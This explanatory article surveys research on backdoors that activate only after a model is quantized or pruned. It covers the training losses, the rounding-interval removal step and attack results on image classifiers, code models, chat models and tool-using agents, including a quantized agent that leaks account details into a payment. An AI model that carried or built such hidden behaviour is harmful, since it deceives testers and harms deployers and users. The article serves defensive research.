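# Backdoors that activate only after a model is pruned or quantized

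## How can compressing a model switch on a backdoor?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that whoever trained the model planted in it, and that stays hidden until some condition holds. In the classic form, the condition is that the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US street signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images, the ones without the trigger, by less than 1%, so a customer who tried the classifier on ordinary photographs would have found very little wrong with it.

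A compression-triggered backdoor becomes active only after someone compresses the model to make it smaller and faster. Compression can replace the usual trigger in the input or be required in addition to it. The full-precision model, which is the model as its maker released it, behaves cleanly. The two common compression methods are quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, and pruning, which deletes some of them. Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) showed in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* that an attacker can create a backdoor that either method activates. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) worked out the quantization case in *Qu-ANTI-zation* at about the same time. In both attacks, the model has already been tampered with when it arrives from the supplier. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls robustness to that kind of poisoning "a critical open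 problem".

### Why people compress models, and who does it

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which multiply the signals passing through it. At 32 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes. Using 8 bits per weight reduces that to 7 gigabytes, and using 4 bits reduces it to 3.5, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Compressed models also run faster. Tian and colleagues cite measurements of a two- to threefold speed-up from 8-bit quantization on phone processors and an eightfold speed-up from pruning on a Samsung Galaxy S10.

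Users very often compress a model themselves after downloading it. According to the *Bitsandbytes documentation* from Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, users can quantize any model to 4 or 8 bits as they load it. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, lets users prune a downloaded model in much the same way. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) distinguish light quantization methods, which users run on their own machines, from more compute-intensive ones that tune the result against sample data. A designated party usually runs the compute-intensive methods once and distributes the finished model.

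*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports from Hugging Face's download logs that, among the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Three organisations that repackage other people's models, partly by quantizing them, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. These figures only cover models that were already quantized when the user downloaded them. Compression is therefore common, and intermediaries do a good deal of it, but the logs don't show how many users download a full-precision model and compress it themselves. This gap may matter little to an attacker, because an intermediary who quantizes a poisoned model in a format the attacker planned for activates the backdoor for everyone downstream.

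### What compression does to the weights

The standard 8-bit form of quantization replaces each number x with a whole number:

Q(x) = round(x/s) + z

Here s is the size of one step on a grid, and z is a whole number that shifts the grid, which helps when the values are not centred on zero. To convert the stored integer back to a weight, the software subtracts z and multiplies by s. The result is the grid point nearest the original x, so each weight can move by up to half a step. One simple choice for weights is to set z to 0 and s to the range of the weights divided by 2⁸, or 256. If the weights run from −1 to 1, a step is about 0.0078 and no weight moves by more than about 0.0039.

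Weights stay fixed once training ends, so choosing s and z for them is easy. Deployers often also quantize the activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, which exist only while the model is running. The software can compute s and z for them on the fly, but this slows the model down. More often, deployers run some sample inputs through the model beforehand and pick the s and z that distort the activations least. These samples, called the calibration data, are typically a few thousand examples drawn at random from the training set. The deployer picks them, so an attacker has to plan without knowing exactly which ones will be used.

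The simplest form of pruning ranks the weights by absolute size and deletes the smallest until a chosen share is gone. For language models pruned without retraining, 50% is a common target. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the model. This tends to preserve accuracy, but it leaves a full-sized grid of numbers with zeros scattered through it, which can still be slow to compute with. Structured pruning removes whole blocks, such as an entire filter (a small pattern detector in an image network), so the layer shrinks and runs faster, but the model usually loses more accuracy or needs retraining. Some newer methods score a weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signals that reach it on sample inputs, so calibration data can matter for pruning as well.

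An attacker can exploit compression because its rules are public and mechanical. Anyone who knows that a tool rounds weights to the nearest step, or drops the smallest ones, can predict fairly well what it will do to a model they are still training.

To build a backdoor that compression switches on, someone has to train the model with compression in mind. Hong and colleagues put an ordinary backdoor in 40 copies of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and then quantized them. Quantization changed the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which a model does what the attacker wanted, by roughly ten percentage points on average. A useful compression-triggered backdoor has to raise that rate from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

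### Two invented examples

Both examples use made-up numbers small enough to check by hand. Suppose a single unit in a network adds up the weights the input reaches. If the total passes a threshold of 1.8, the model gives the answer the attacker wants.

Suppose the deployer rounds weights to steps of 0.1, so s = 0.1 and z = 0. The trigger reaches ten weights of 0.16 each, which sum to 1.6. This is below the threshold, so the backdoor stays inactive. Rounding raises each weight to 0.2 and the sum to 2.0, which is above the threshold. A clean input might instead reach five weights of 0.16 and five of 0.14, which sum to 1.5. Rounding raises the first five to 0.2 and lowers the other five to 0.1, so the sum is still 1.5.

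So the rounding errors cancel on the clean input and add up on the trigger, even though no weight has moved by more than 0.04. Real 8-bit steps are much smaller than 0.1. With the step of 0.0078 from above, at least 52 weights would all have to round up to lift the total from 1.6 past 1.8. A single unit in an image network can have thousands of incoming weights, so this is not a major obstacle.

**Pruning.** This time the trigger reaches five weights, one of +2.0 and four of −0.5. They sum to zero, so the trigger has no effect on the full-precision model. The deployer then prunes the small weights, which removes all four −0.5s and leaves the +2.0. The total is now 2.0, which passes the threshold. A clean input that reaches none of these five weights scores the same before and after pruning.

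The pruning attack that Egashira and colleagues later built for language models uses this kind of cancellation. It puts the bad behaviour in weights that pruning will probably keep and offsets it with weights that pruning will probably remove. In a real network, the attacker sets these weights through training, across many layers at once, rather than by hand, and the cancellation is rarely as exact as in this example.

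### Who checks what

Tian and colleagues consider three parties, whereas Gu and colleagues' account of the classic backdoor has two, a trainer and a user who accepts the model if it scores well enough on the user's held-out examples.

The malicious trainer controls all of training and publishes the model. The trainer does not control how others will compress it, but can make a decent guess because most people use the same few tools. The tester, who might be a model repository maintainer or an independent security service, runs the best available backdoor detectors on the full-precision model without considering that anyone will compress it later. The deployer downloads the model, trusts the tester's verdict, compresses the model and checks that it is still accurate, but does not test it for backdoors. The attack succeeds if the full-precision model passes the tester's checks and the compressed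 model has a working backdoor.

The tester is the least realistic part of this scenario. Tian and colleagues conceded that repositories did not commonly screen for backdoors at the time, but they expected this to change. Their argument depends on that expectation, because if nobody looks for backdoors, an attacker has little reason to bother with compression when a classic backdoor already survives an accuracy check. The careless deployer is more plausible. Screening took a lot of computation (one leading detector required its user to train thousands of extra models), and few people had any reason to think that compression could invalidate a clean result.

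The trainer's goal fits in one line. Write f for the full-precision model and f̂ for the compressed one. Let x be a clean input, y its correct label and t the wrong label that the attacker has chosen. Then, for every x in the task's data:

f(x) = y, f̂(x) = y, f(x with trigger) = y, f̂(x with trigger) = t

Tian and colleagues used a white square on the image as the trigger in their experiments. The table lists the four conditions, with the totals from the rounding example in brackets.

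| | Full-precision model f | Compressed model f̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | y (1.5) | y (1.5) |
| Input with trigger | y (1.6) | t (2.0) |

The tester checks only the left column, where every answer is correct. The deployer's accuracy check covers the top right cell, which is also correct. Nobody checks the bottom right cell. A classic backdoor would produce t in both cells of the bottom row, so the tester could detect it.

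### Backdoors that need no trigger

The goal above requires someone to compress the model and someone to give it an input containing the trigger. Other attacks need only the compression. The two kinds of attack are easy to confuse, partly because researchers call both "backdoors".

Hong and colleagues demonstrate attacks with and without a trigger in the same paper. In one without a trigger, they retrained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, so that it scored 93.2% at 32 bits on a benchmark with ten classes of small photographs, but 10.0% at 8 bits, no better than guessing. An untampered copy stayed at 93.6%. Because the compressed model fails on all classes, any deployer who checks accuracy would notice at once, so the attack is closer to sabotage than to a hidden backdoor. A narrower version, which is harder to spot, reduced accuracy on one chosen class from 98.9% to 0.0% at 8 bits,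 while accuracy on the other nine held at around 92%. Their separate backdoor attack, like the one by Tian and colleagues, affects only images that contain the trigger.

With language models, researchers mostly speak of quantization-conditioned attacks, and most of these need no trigger. *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), a paper on defences, includes in its definition that quantization itself is the activating condition. In one case from Egashira and colleagues' 2024 paper, a code-writing model given ordinary requests produced secure code 82.6% of the time at full precision and less than 3% of the time after 8-bit quantization. Some attacks on language models do need a trigger, however. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) describes attacks on language-model agents, which carry out actions through software tools, where the harmful action requires both quantization and a trigger in the input. The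 need for a trigger therefore does not separate attacks on image models from attacks on language models.

After releasing a model whose backdoor needs a trigger, the attacker must still find out where the compressed version is running and get the trigger into its input. Tian and colleagues leave this out of their study, though they suggest that an attacker could scan app markets for products that use the model. Without a trigger, the attacker has nothing more to do, since every user of the compressed model gets the bad behaviour. This also makes the backdoor easier to catch, because anyone who tests the compressed model for that behaviour will see it. A general quality check may well miss it, though. The quantized code model scored 19.8% on a standard test of whether its programs work, compared with 20.2% for the original, untampered model.

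## What did Tian and colleagues build, and how well did it work?

Tian and colleagues turned the attacker's goal into a training objective. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. Their loss has one term for each of the attacker's four conditions. Leaving out the factors that weight the terms, the loss for one image is:

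loss = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x with trigger), y) + ℓ(f̂(x), y) + ℓ(f̂(x with trigger), t)

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer moves away from the label paired with it. The first two terms keep the full-precision model clean, and the last two train the backdoor into the compressed model.

At the start of each training step, the software compresses the current weights to get f̂, scores both versions and then adjusts only the full-precision weights. Over many steps, this finds weights that behave well as they are but badly once someone compresses them. The first two terms are necessary. When Tian and colleagues trained with only the last two, a backdoor detector could usually tell the full-precision models from clean ones.

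### Training through a rounding step

Training adjusts each weight using the gradient, which is the slope of the loss as that weight changes. Rounding makes this slope zero almost everywhere. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, 0.16 and 0.161 both become 0.2. The small change has no effect on the compressed model, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weight. The only exceptions are points halfway between two steps, where the rounded value jumps.

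The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which engineers already used to prepare ordinary networks for quantization. The software uses the rounded weights to compute the model's answer, but skips the rounding when it computes the gradient. It therefore treats a change of 0.001 in the original weight as a change of 0.001 in the rounded one. That is wrong for almost any single change, but a weight that keeps increasing eventually rounds to the next value, so the gradient's direction is inexact but usable.

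The deployer will probably round both the weights and the activations, but the grid for the activations depends on calibration data the attacker never sees. Tian and colleagues rounded only the weights during training so they didn't have to guess this grid, which also made training faster. The backdoor therefore relies on weight rounding alone.

### Predicting what the deployer will prune

For pruning, the main difficulty is predicting which weights will be removed. Tian and colleagues assumed that the deployer gives an automatic tool an overall pruning rate, such as 0.3, and lets the tool set how much to remove from each layer. Those amounts depend on the model, which the attacker is still training.

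Tian and colleagues solved this by pruning a clean model of the same design, noting the pruning rate for each layer and training the backdoored model for those rates. If the tool chose different rates for the finished model, they trained it again with the new ones. In one experiment without the distillation described below, this raised the attack success rate from 73.1% to 98.2%.

An attacker who knows only a likely range of pruning rates needs a backdoor that works across the whole range. In this version, each training step makes three pruned copies of the model: one at the bottom of the range, one at the top and one at a random rate in between. The loss averages over the three copies.

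### The distilled variant

A detector can flag a model that gives all the right answers, for example because its confidence is unusual. Tian and colleagues therefore built a second variant that imitates a clean model more closely. The attacker first trains a clean model and records the probabilities it gives to every class, say 90% cat and 8% dog. The full-precision backdoored model then learns to reproduce those probabilities, whereas the standard variant learns only the correct label. The attacker also alters training images to make the two models disagree as much as possible, and trains the backdoored model on those as well.

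Tian and colleagues call this the distilled attack, after distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. It made most of their pruning attacks on one of the two datasets harder to detect, but it puts more constraints on the same weights.

### How often the backdoor worked

Tian and colleagues trained three common image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNet, on each of two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes of everyday objects and animals) and GTSRB (43 classes of German traffic signs). They repeated each distilled quantization attack ten times and each known-rate pruning attack five times, varying the target class. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the distilled variant.

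| | 8-bit, mean (median) | 8-bit, calibrated on house numbers, mean (median) | Pruned at a known rate of 0.3, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 89.7 (99.8) | 78.7 (98.2) | 89.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.4 (98.9) | 70.4 (77.2) | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 99.7 (99.7) | 95.4 (97.4) | 91.0 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 87.3 (97.9) | 60.2 (54.5) | 92.8 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.9 (99.9) | 99.1 (99.8) | 99.4 |
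| GTSRB, MobileNet | 82.7 (99.7) | 56.9 (53.2) | 99.2 |

Before compression, the models classified over 90% of triggered images correctly, so the backdoor was inactive. Their accuracy on clean images was at most 0.9 percentage points below that of untampered models, and quantization lowered it by at most another 0.4 points. Pruning lowered it by up to about 4 points, but people who prune a model expect some loss.

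The gap between means and medians in the first column comes from a few runs that failed badly. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the mean is 89.7% with a standard deviation of 29.9, which is what nine runs at about 99.7% and one at zero would give. These failures don't protect anyone, since the attacker can test each model by compressing it and then publish one that works. Tian and colleagues say that an attacker may have to repeat the training and pick the better results.

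The standard variant was much steadier under quantization, with means from 96.6% to 100% and no standard deviation above 6.5. But it lowered accuracy more. VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 lost 2.5 points at full precision, compared with 0.3 for the distilled variant.

The attack was only slightly less effective when the attacker didn't know the pruning rate. Models trained to work across pruning rates from 0.3 to 0.5 had attack success rates of at least 89% throughout that range, except VGG-16 on GTSRB, which reached 65% at a rate of 0.3. Models trained for exactly 0.3 often lost their backdoor quickly as the rate changed.

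### Where the attack weakens

The middle column of the table shows the results when the deployer calibrated the quantizer on photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like either training set. The mean fell as low as 56.9%, though ResNet-18 on GTSRB barely changed. More similar images lowered the mean less. With Chinese traffic signs in place of German ones, MobileNet's mean dropped from 82.7% to 61.1%, but ResNet-18's stayed at 99.9%. The attack therefore still depends partly on the calibration data, even when the attacker ignores the activations during training. The deployer gets no warning either way, because accuracy on clean images varied by no more than 0.1 points between calibration sets.

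Changing the pruning method affects the attacks more if the new method works on a different principle. Tian and colleagues designed the attacks for a tool that ranks filters by the sum of their weights' absolute values. Ranking them by the sum of squares made little difference. They also tried FPGM, which removes the filters that others in the layer can most easily replace. FPGM damaged accuracy at lower pruning rates, so they compared models at rates a deployer would still accept. Of the six models trained for an unknown pruning rate, four kept attack success rates above 70% in the better of the two variants, and two of those were above 95%. Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on GTSRB.

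The backdoors did not transfer between quantizers. Tian and colleagues trained them for the quantizer that the machine-learning framework PyTorch provides for ARM processors, the kind found in phones. When they quantized the same models with PyTorch's quantizer for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers, the backdoors stayed inactive. The researchers don't consider this a serious obstacle, because there are so few quantizers that an attacker can guess the right one. That is reasonable for an attacker targeting a particular phone app. But if an attacker publishes a model for general use, the backdoor will stay inactive for everyone who quantizes it for the other type of processor, unless a single model can be trained for both quantizers, which the researchers did not try.

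Tian and colleagues argue that quantization is generally harder to exploit than pruning, partly because the straight-through estimator gives inexact gradients, so training finds worse solutions. Quantization also changes the model less, since it only shifts each weight slightly, whereas pruning deletes weights and so gives the attacker more room. Adding the distillation goal to a problem that is already this constrained would then explain the failed runs.

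The results support this explanation only for the distilled variant. Without distillation, quantization attacks did at least as well as pruning attacks, whose means ranged from 80.5% to 99.3% even after the retraining for ResNet-18. Some of the pruning attacks' shortfall may come from wrongly predicted layer rates, so the comparison doesn't refute the explanation. But it suggests that quantization alone is not very hard to exploit.

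The last limitation is that the attack assumes nobody changes the released model before compressing it. Many deployers first fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Tian and colleagues left attacks that survive fine-tuning for future work.

### The other attacks of 2021

Tian and colleagues claimed in their April 2021 preprint to be the first to hide a backdoor using compression, and Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) also credit them with this in *Nearest is Not Dearest*. By the time of the journal version, several other groups had published quantization attacks, including one aimed at the tools in Google's TensorFlow framework. Li and colleagues summarise all of these attacks with a single loss, which has the same four terms as the one above.

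Hong and colleagues added up the loss over several bit-widths so that one model's backdoor could work against deployers who quantize to different precisions. At 8 bits, the backdoor succeeded 94% to 99% of the time in five of six settings. The exception was VGG16 on CIFAR-10, where it succeeded 30.8% of the time at 8 bits, close to the 29.3% at full precision, but 96.2% at 4 bits. Tian and colleagues' backdoor did work on VGG16 at 8 bits. They describe their problem as harder because Hong and colleagues wrote their own quantization code and left out the search for the best activation grid.

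Hong and colleagues confirmed the limitation that Tian and colleagues admit to. When they fine-tuned a backdoored ResNet18 on a small part of the training data and then quantized it to 8 bits, the attack's success rate was 11.0%, which is about chance. Adding random noise as large as the rounding errors instead of fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor, which still worked 97.8% of the time.

Retraining only the last layer, a common shortcut when adapting a model to a new task, didn't remove the backdoor either. The adapted model put 70% of triggered images in one class, but it wasn't the class the attacker had chosen, so the attacker had lost control of the backdoor.

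The choice of quantizer mattered too. Some quantizers use one grid for a whole layer, and others use a separate grid for each filter. Backdoors trained for separate grids also worked with a shared one, but not the other way round. One method that picks its grids to minimise the total rounding error cut the backdoor's success rate at 8 bits to 25.0%. Most of that protection came from clipping extreme activations, and the success rate rose to 88% when clipping was turned off.

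Hong and colleagues also showed that the attacker does not have to supply the whole model. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. When 5 of 100 participants were malicious, the backdoor's success rate in the 4-bit version of the shared model rose from 20% to 81% over 350 rounds of training.

In *Understanding the Threats of Trojaned Quantized Neural Network in Model Supply Chains* (2021), Pan and colleagues studied third parties who distribute ready-quantized models. Their attack, QUASI, reached a success rate of nearly 100% in the quantized model. They stress that the supplier has deniability, because a suspicious victim who examines the original full-precision model will find that the trigger has no effect on it.

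### How small a change can activate a backdoor?

All of these attacks depend on compression changing the weights enough. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, worked out how much is enough. Their first result gives the smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen new output. For one input, it reduces to:

smallest change = ‖d‖ / ‖z‖

Here z is the list of signals entering the layer, d is the shift in the layer's output that would produce the new answer, and the bars stand for length (the square root of the sum of squares). In the invented rounding example from earlier, the trigger sent a signal of 1 through ten weights, and the total had to rise by 0.2 to reach the threshold. So ‖z‖ is √10, or about 3.16, and the smallest sufficient change to the weights has length about 0.063. Rounding to steps of 0.1 moved each weight by 0.04,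 a change of length about 0.126, which is enough. With 8-bit steps, the change could not exceed about 0.012, which is too little.

The exact formula requires that one can work backwards from the network's output to the layer in question, which is not strictly true of most modern networks. The second result is looser but applies to any network and to changes in all layers at once. Compression can change the model's answer on an input only if:

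γ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

The margin γ is the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. ‖Δθ‖ is the size of the total change in the weights, and L is the most the scores can move per unit of that change. The √2 covers the worst case, in which the correct class's score falls and another class's score rises by the same amount. If the right-hand side is smaller than the margin, the predicted class cannot change and the backdoor cannot activate on that input.

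Evans and Tanner tested this bound on one image and a ResNet18 with a pruning-activated backdoor. The margin was 2.55. With 10% of the weights pruned, the right-hand side was 1.61, which is below the margin and so rules out a change of class. From 11% the bound no longer ruled it out, but the class didn't change until 17%, when the right-hand side had reached 72.87.

The bound is therefore very cautious, though the gap is modest when measured in pruning rates. The 10% figure is also not strictly guaranteed, because they estimated L at the original weights, and a guarantee would need its largest value over all the weights between the original and pruned ones. A tester also couldn't measure the relevant margin, because it is the margin on triggered images and the tester doesn't know the trigger.

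They also trained their own backdoored models with essentially the same four-term loss, and counted an attack as successful above 70%. For quantization they reused code from Hong and colleagues, so that part is a replication. The table shows the mildest compression they tested that activated each backdoor. Tiny ImageNet, the second dataset in the table, has 200 classes of small photographs.

| | CIFAR-10, quantized | CIFAR-10, pruned | Tiny ImageNet, quantized | Tiny ImageNet, pruned |
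|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8-bit | 10% | 8-bit | 10% |
| VGG16 | 4-bit | 10% | 8-bit | 10% |
| ResNet18 | 8-bit | 20% | 8-bit | 10% |
| MobileNetV2 | 8-bit | 50% | 8-bit | 50% |

The attack on VGG16 with CIFAR-10 needed 4-bit quantization, as it had for Hong and colleagues. A 4-bit grid is 16 times coarser than an 8-bit one, so it allows much larger changes in the weights. MobileNetV2 withstood light pruning because pruning first removes its many tiny weights, which hardly affect the model. This resistance applies to pruning individual weights. Tian and colleagues tested a related MobileNet with a tool that removes whole filters, and its backdoor was active at a pruning rate of 0.3.

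Evans and Tanner activated a backdoor with a third kind of compression, low-rank approximation, which replaces a layer's grid of weights with a simpler one built from fewer independent patterns. On CIFAR-10, reducing the last layer from ten patterns to eight raised the attack success rate from about 10% to between 95% and 98%.

They also tried pruning on two language models that answer questions about a text. For RoBERTa, an older and fairly small model, removing 5% of the weights raised the backdoor's success rate from 1.0% to 99.7% and left accuracy unchanged. The result for the larger Phi-2 was much less convincing. Its backdoor already worked 32% of the time before pruning. Removing 20% of the weights activated it fully but also cut accuracy from 90% to 64.5%, a drop that a deployer would notice.

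## How did the idea carry over to large language models?

Most attacks on language models follow a two-stage method instead of using Tian and colleagues' joint loss. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this method for image classifiers. Ma and colleagues had tried training the clean and backdoored versions together and found this "extremely unstable and ineffective".

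In the first stage, the attacker trains an ordinary backdoored classifier, whose backdoor would survive quantization. In the second stage, the removal step, the attacker retrains the full-precision model on triggered images with their correct labels until the trigger stops working, while keeping the weights close enough to their old values that they still round to the same numbers. The full-precision model therefore no longer has the backdoor, but it returns when the model is quantized.

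Ma and colleagues tested three classifiers on three sets of images. After 8-bit quantization with TensorFlow Lite, Google's toolkit for phones and small devices, the attack success rate was close to 100%. They reported the attack to Google, whose team confirmed that adjusting TensorFlow Lite would not stop it, because the weakness comes from post-training quantization in general.

Their judgment of joint training seems too harsh, since the standard variant of Tian and colleagues' attack averaged at least 96.6%. It better fits the distilled variant, which failed in a few runs. But the two-stage method has another advantage, which mattered more once researchers turned to language models.

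### Two models with the same rounded weights

Quantization rounds a model's weights. When they are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, anything from 0.15 to 0.25 becomes 0.2. Many different full-precision models, not all of which behave alike, therefore turn into the same quantized model. This lets an attacker start with a malicious model and look for a clean one that rounds to the same weights.

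The invented rounding example from earlier also works in this direction. The attacker starts with ten weights of 0.2, which sum to 2.0 and pass the threshold of 1.8. The removal step lowers each weight to 0.16, so the sum falls to 1.6 and the backdoor becomes inactive. Each weight still rounds to 0.2, so quantization restores the sum to 2.0 and reactivates the backdoor.

In their 2024 paper, Egashira and colleagues applied this principle to language models. They targeted three quantization methods that users can run as they load a model: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and NF4 and FP4, which use 4. All three split the weights into blocks, divide each block by its largest absolute weight s, and round each result to the nearest value on a fixed list. If a weight rounds to the value αⱼ, it can lie anywhere in this range without changing the quantized model:

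s · (αⱼ₋₁ + αⱼ)/2 to s · (αⱼ + αⱼ₊₁)/2

These are the midpoints between αⱼ and its two neighbours on the list. With s = 1 and neighbours at 0.1 and 0.3, the range for 0.2 runs from 0.15 to 0.25. During the removal step, the attacker moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge. The attacker also keeps the largest weight in each block fixed so that s doesn't change. To prepare for several quantization methods at once, the attacker works out the range for each method and uses only the overlap.

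The removal step cannot weaken the backdoor in the quantized model, because that model stays identical to the one the attacker planted. Tian and colleagues' joint loss gives no such guarantee, since it only rewards a working backdoor in the compressed model. The attacker still cannot be sure of getting a clean full-precision model, because the ranges may be too narrow to contain one, but Egashira and colleagues found that they were wide enough in practice.

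### What the 2024 attack achieved

In the main experiment, Egashira and colleagues first trained code-writing models to produce insecure code on ordinary requests, with no trigger. They then used the removal step to teach the full-precision versions to write secure code. The table shows the percentage of programs without a security flaw, on test cases for the four kinds of Python vulnerability that the training targeted.

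| | Original model | Attacked, full precision | LLM.int8() | FP4 | NF4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1 | 79.8 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| StarCoder-7b | 78.1 | 77.1 | 12.7 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 17.9 | 22.2 |

Three of the four attacked models wrote more secure code at full precision than the originals did. An attacker could advertise this improvement to attract users. The attack was harder to hide in Phi-2. Its score on a standard programming test fell from 51.3% in the original to between 41.5% and 43.6% after quantization, though quantization alone may have caused some of that drop.

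Two other attacks in the same paper changed how general-purpose models answer everyday questions. In the over-refusal attack, quantized models refused up to 39.1% of harmless requests and gave a reason. In the content-injection attack, up to 74.7% of the quantized models' answers mentioned McDonald's.

### Stronger attacks on the same quantizers

Later researchers raised these rates. In *Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models*, Dong, Li and Guo (2025) targeted safety training, so that the quantized model answers harmful requests that the full-precision model refuses. They report that this attack, which they call Q-Misalign, persists even if someone fine-tunes the model afterwards. Tian and colleagues had left that problem for future work.

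Earlier attacks mostly trained the model to make the attacker's preferred answer more likely. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) also made the unwanted answer to the same prompt less likely, which widens the gap between the two probabilities. They tested four small models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion. The highest success rates were 86.0% for over-refusal, 97.7% for jailbreaks (answering harmful requests) and 92.4% for inserting advertisements.

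They also ran the two earlier attacks on the same models. The table shows the range of attack success rates, in percent, across the three quantization methods for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights.

| | Over-refusal | Jailbreak | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues' 2024 attack | 18.0–25.3 | 82.1–88.9 | 22.9–24.9 |
| Q-Misalign | 17.3–24.7 | 74.0–78.3 | 20.2–24.6 |
| Song and colleagues | 62.7–72.7 | 93.9–96.2 | 69.4–75.7 |

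The gains are large for over-refusal and advertisements. But the 2024 attack inserted its advertisement in only about a quarter of answers in these tests, compared with up to 74.7% in the original paper, which used older models. Success therefore depends a good deal on the model and set-up. The jailbreak figures may also be too high, because Song and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it was useless.

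### Agents that act on the hidden behaviour

An agent can carry out a malicious instruction before anyone has read it. Liu and Yan first tried the 2024 method on tool-using models and found that it damaged their ability to call tools, which the attack relied on. The backdoor survived quantization, but the model made about five tool calls on ordinary requests instead of the expected one, so any basic check would reject it.

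Their own attack, AgentQ, changes only some of the model's layers and leaves alone those that matter most for formatting tool calls. They tested it on three sizes each of Qwen3.5 and Hammer2.1, from 1.5 to 9 billion weights. At full precision, the backdoor never activated in their tests. After quantization, it worked on 76% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the model and task. Each figure is for whichever of the three quantization methods suited the attack best, so a typical user's risk would be somewhat lower.

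AgentQ needs a trigger, but the attacker doesn't have to get it into the user's message. Liu and Yan placed it in text that a tool returned to the agent, and the quantized 9-billion-weight Qwen model acted on it in all 30 trials. In a simulated banking task, a quantized agent copied private account details from earlier in the session into an outgoing payment. It did this in all 20 attempts for each secret tested, and never at full precision. For agents that read outside content, placing the trigger in that content largely removes the delivery problem that Tian and colleagues set aside.

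### Formats without exact ranges

The 2024 attack relies on knowing exactly how far each weight can move before it rounds differently. That is impossible for the k-quants, a family of quantization methods in GGUF, the file format that the programs llama.cpp and Ollama use to run models on personal computers. A k-quant searches for the grid that best fits a whole group of weights, so moving one weight can shift the grid and change how the others round.

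Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) got around this in *Mind the Gap* by using ranges that usually work. They let most weights move only between their original value and the value they round to. For example, if 0.16 rounds to 0.2, the weight may rise towards 0.2 but may not fall. This reduces the rounding error, so most weights keep their rounded value, although this isn't guaranteed.

The looser ranges were enough for the attack to work. In tests on three language models and nine k-quant types, the researchers report that the full-precision and quantized versions differed by 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for content injection and 30.1 for over-refusal. Hugging Face hosted more than 70,000 k-quant models when the paper came out, and intermediaries, rather than users, commonly make them.

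### The pruning attack

In October 2025, Egashira and colleagues moved from quantization to pruning. Their attack uses the cancellation from the invented pruning example, and only a small set of weights offsets the bad behaviour.

The attacker has to predict which weights pruning will remove without knowing which of vLLM's three pruning methods the user will pick. Magnitude pruning ranks weights by size alone, and Wanda ranks them by size times the strength of their input signal. SparseGPT uses a related but more complex score, then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. The three scores agree closely enough that the researchers could use Wanda's alone to prepare for all three methods. Even when the user calibrated on different text from the attacker's, pruning removed more than 99% of the offsetting weights in most cases.

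They tested five models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for the three they focus on.

| | Before pruning | Magnitude, 20% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, Qwen2.5 | 9.3 | 95.7 | 93.0 | 86.7 |
| Jailbreak, Llama 3.1 | 2.0 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 36.0 |
| Jailbreak, OLMo 2 | 3.0 | 94.3 | 80.7 | 89.3 |
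| Over-refusal, Qwen2.5 | 1.1 | 93.9 | 98.4 | 67.8 |
| Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 | 0.5 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 78.3 |
| Over-refusal, OLMo 2 | 2.1 | 92.7 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| Content injection, Qwen2.5 | 0.1 | 92.2 | 99.5 | 62.1 |
| Content injection, Llama 3.1 | 0.1 | 94.3 | 98.8 | 34.0 |
| Content injection, OLMo 2 | 0.9 | 61.5 | 96.6 | 53.2 |

SparseGPT weakened the attack considerably, especially on Llama. When it removed only 20% of Llama's weights, content injection succeeded 9.1% of the time. When it removed two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some hardware runs faster, the jailbreak rate was 19.3%, barely above the 18.7% for an untampered Llama pruned the same way. SparseGPT probably weakens the attack because its final adjustment, which is designed to preserve each layer's output, partly restores the cancellation.

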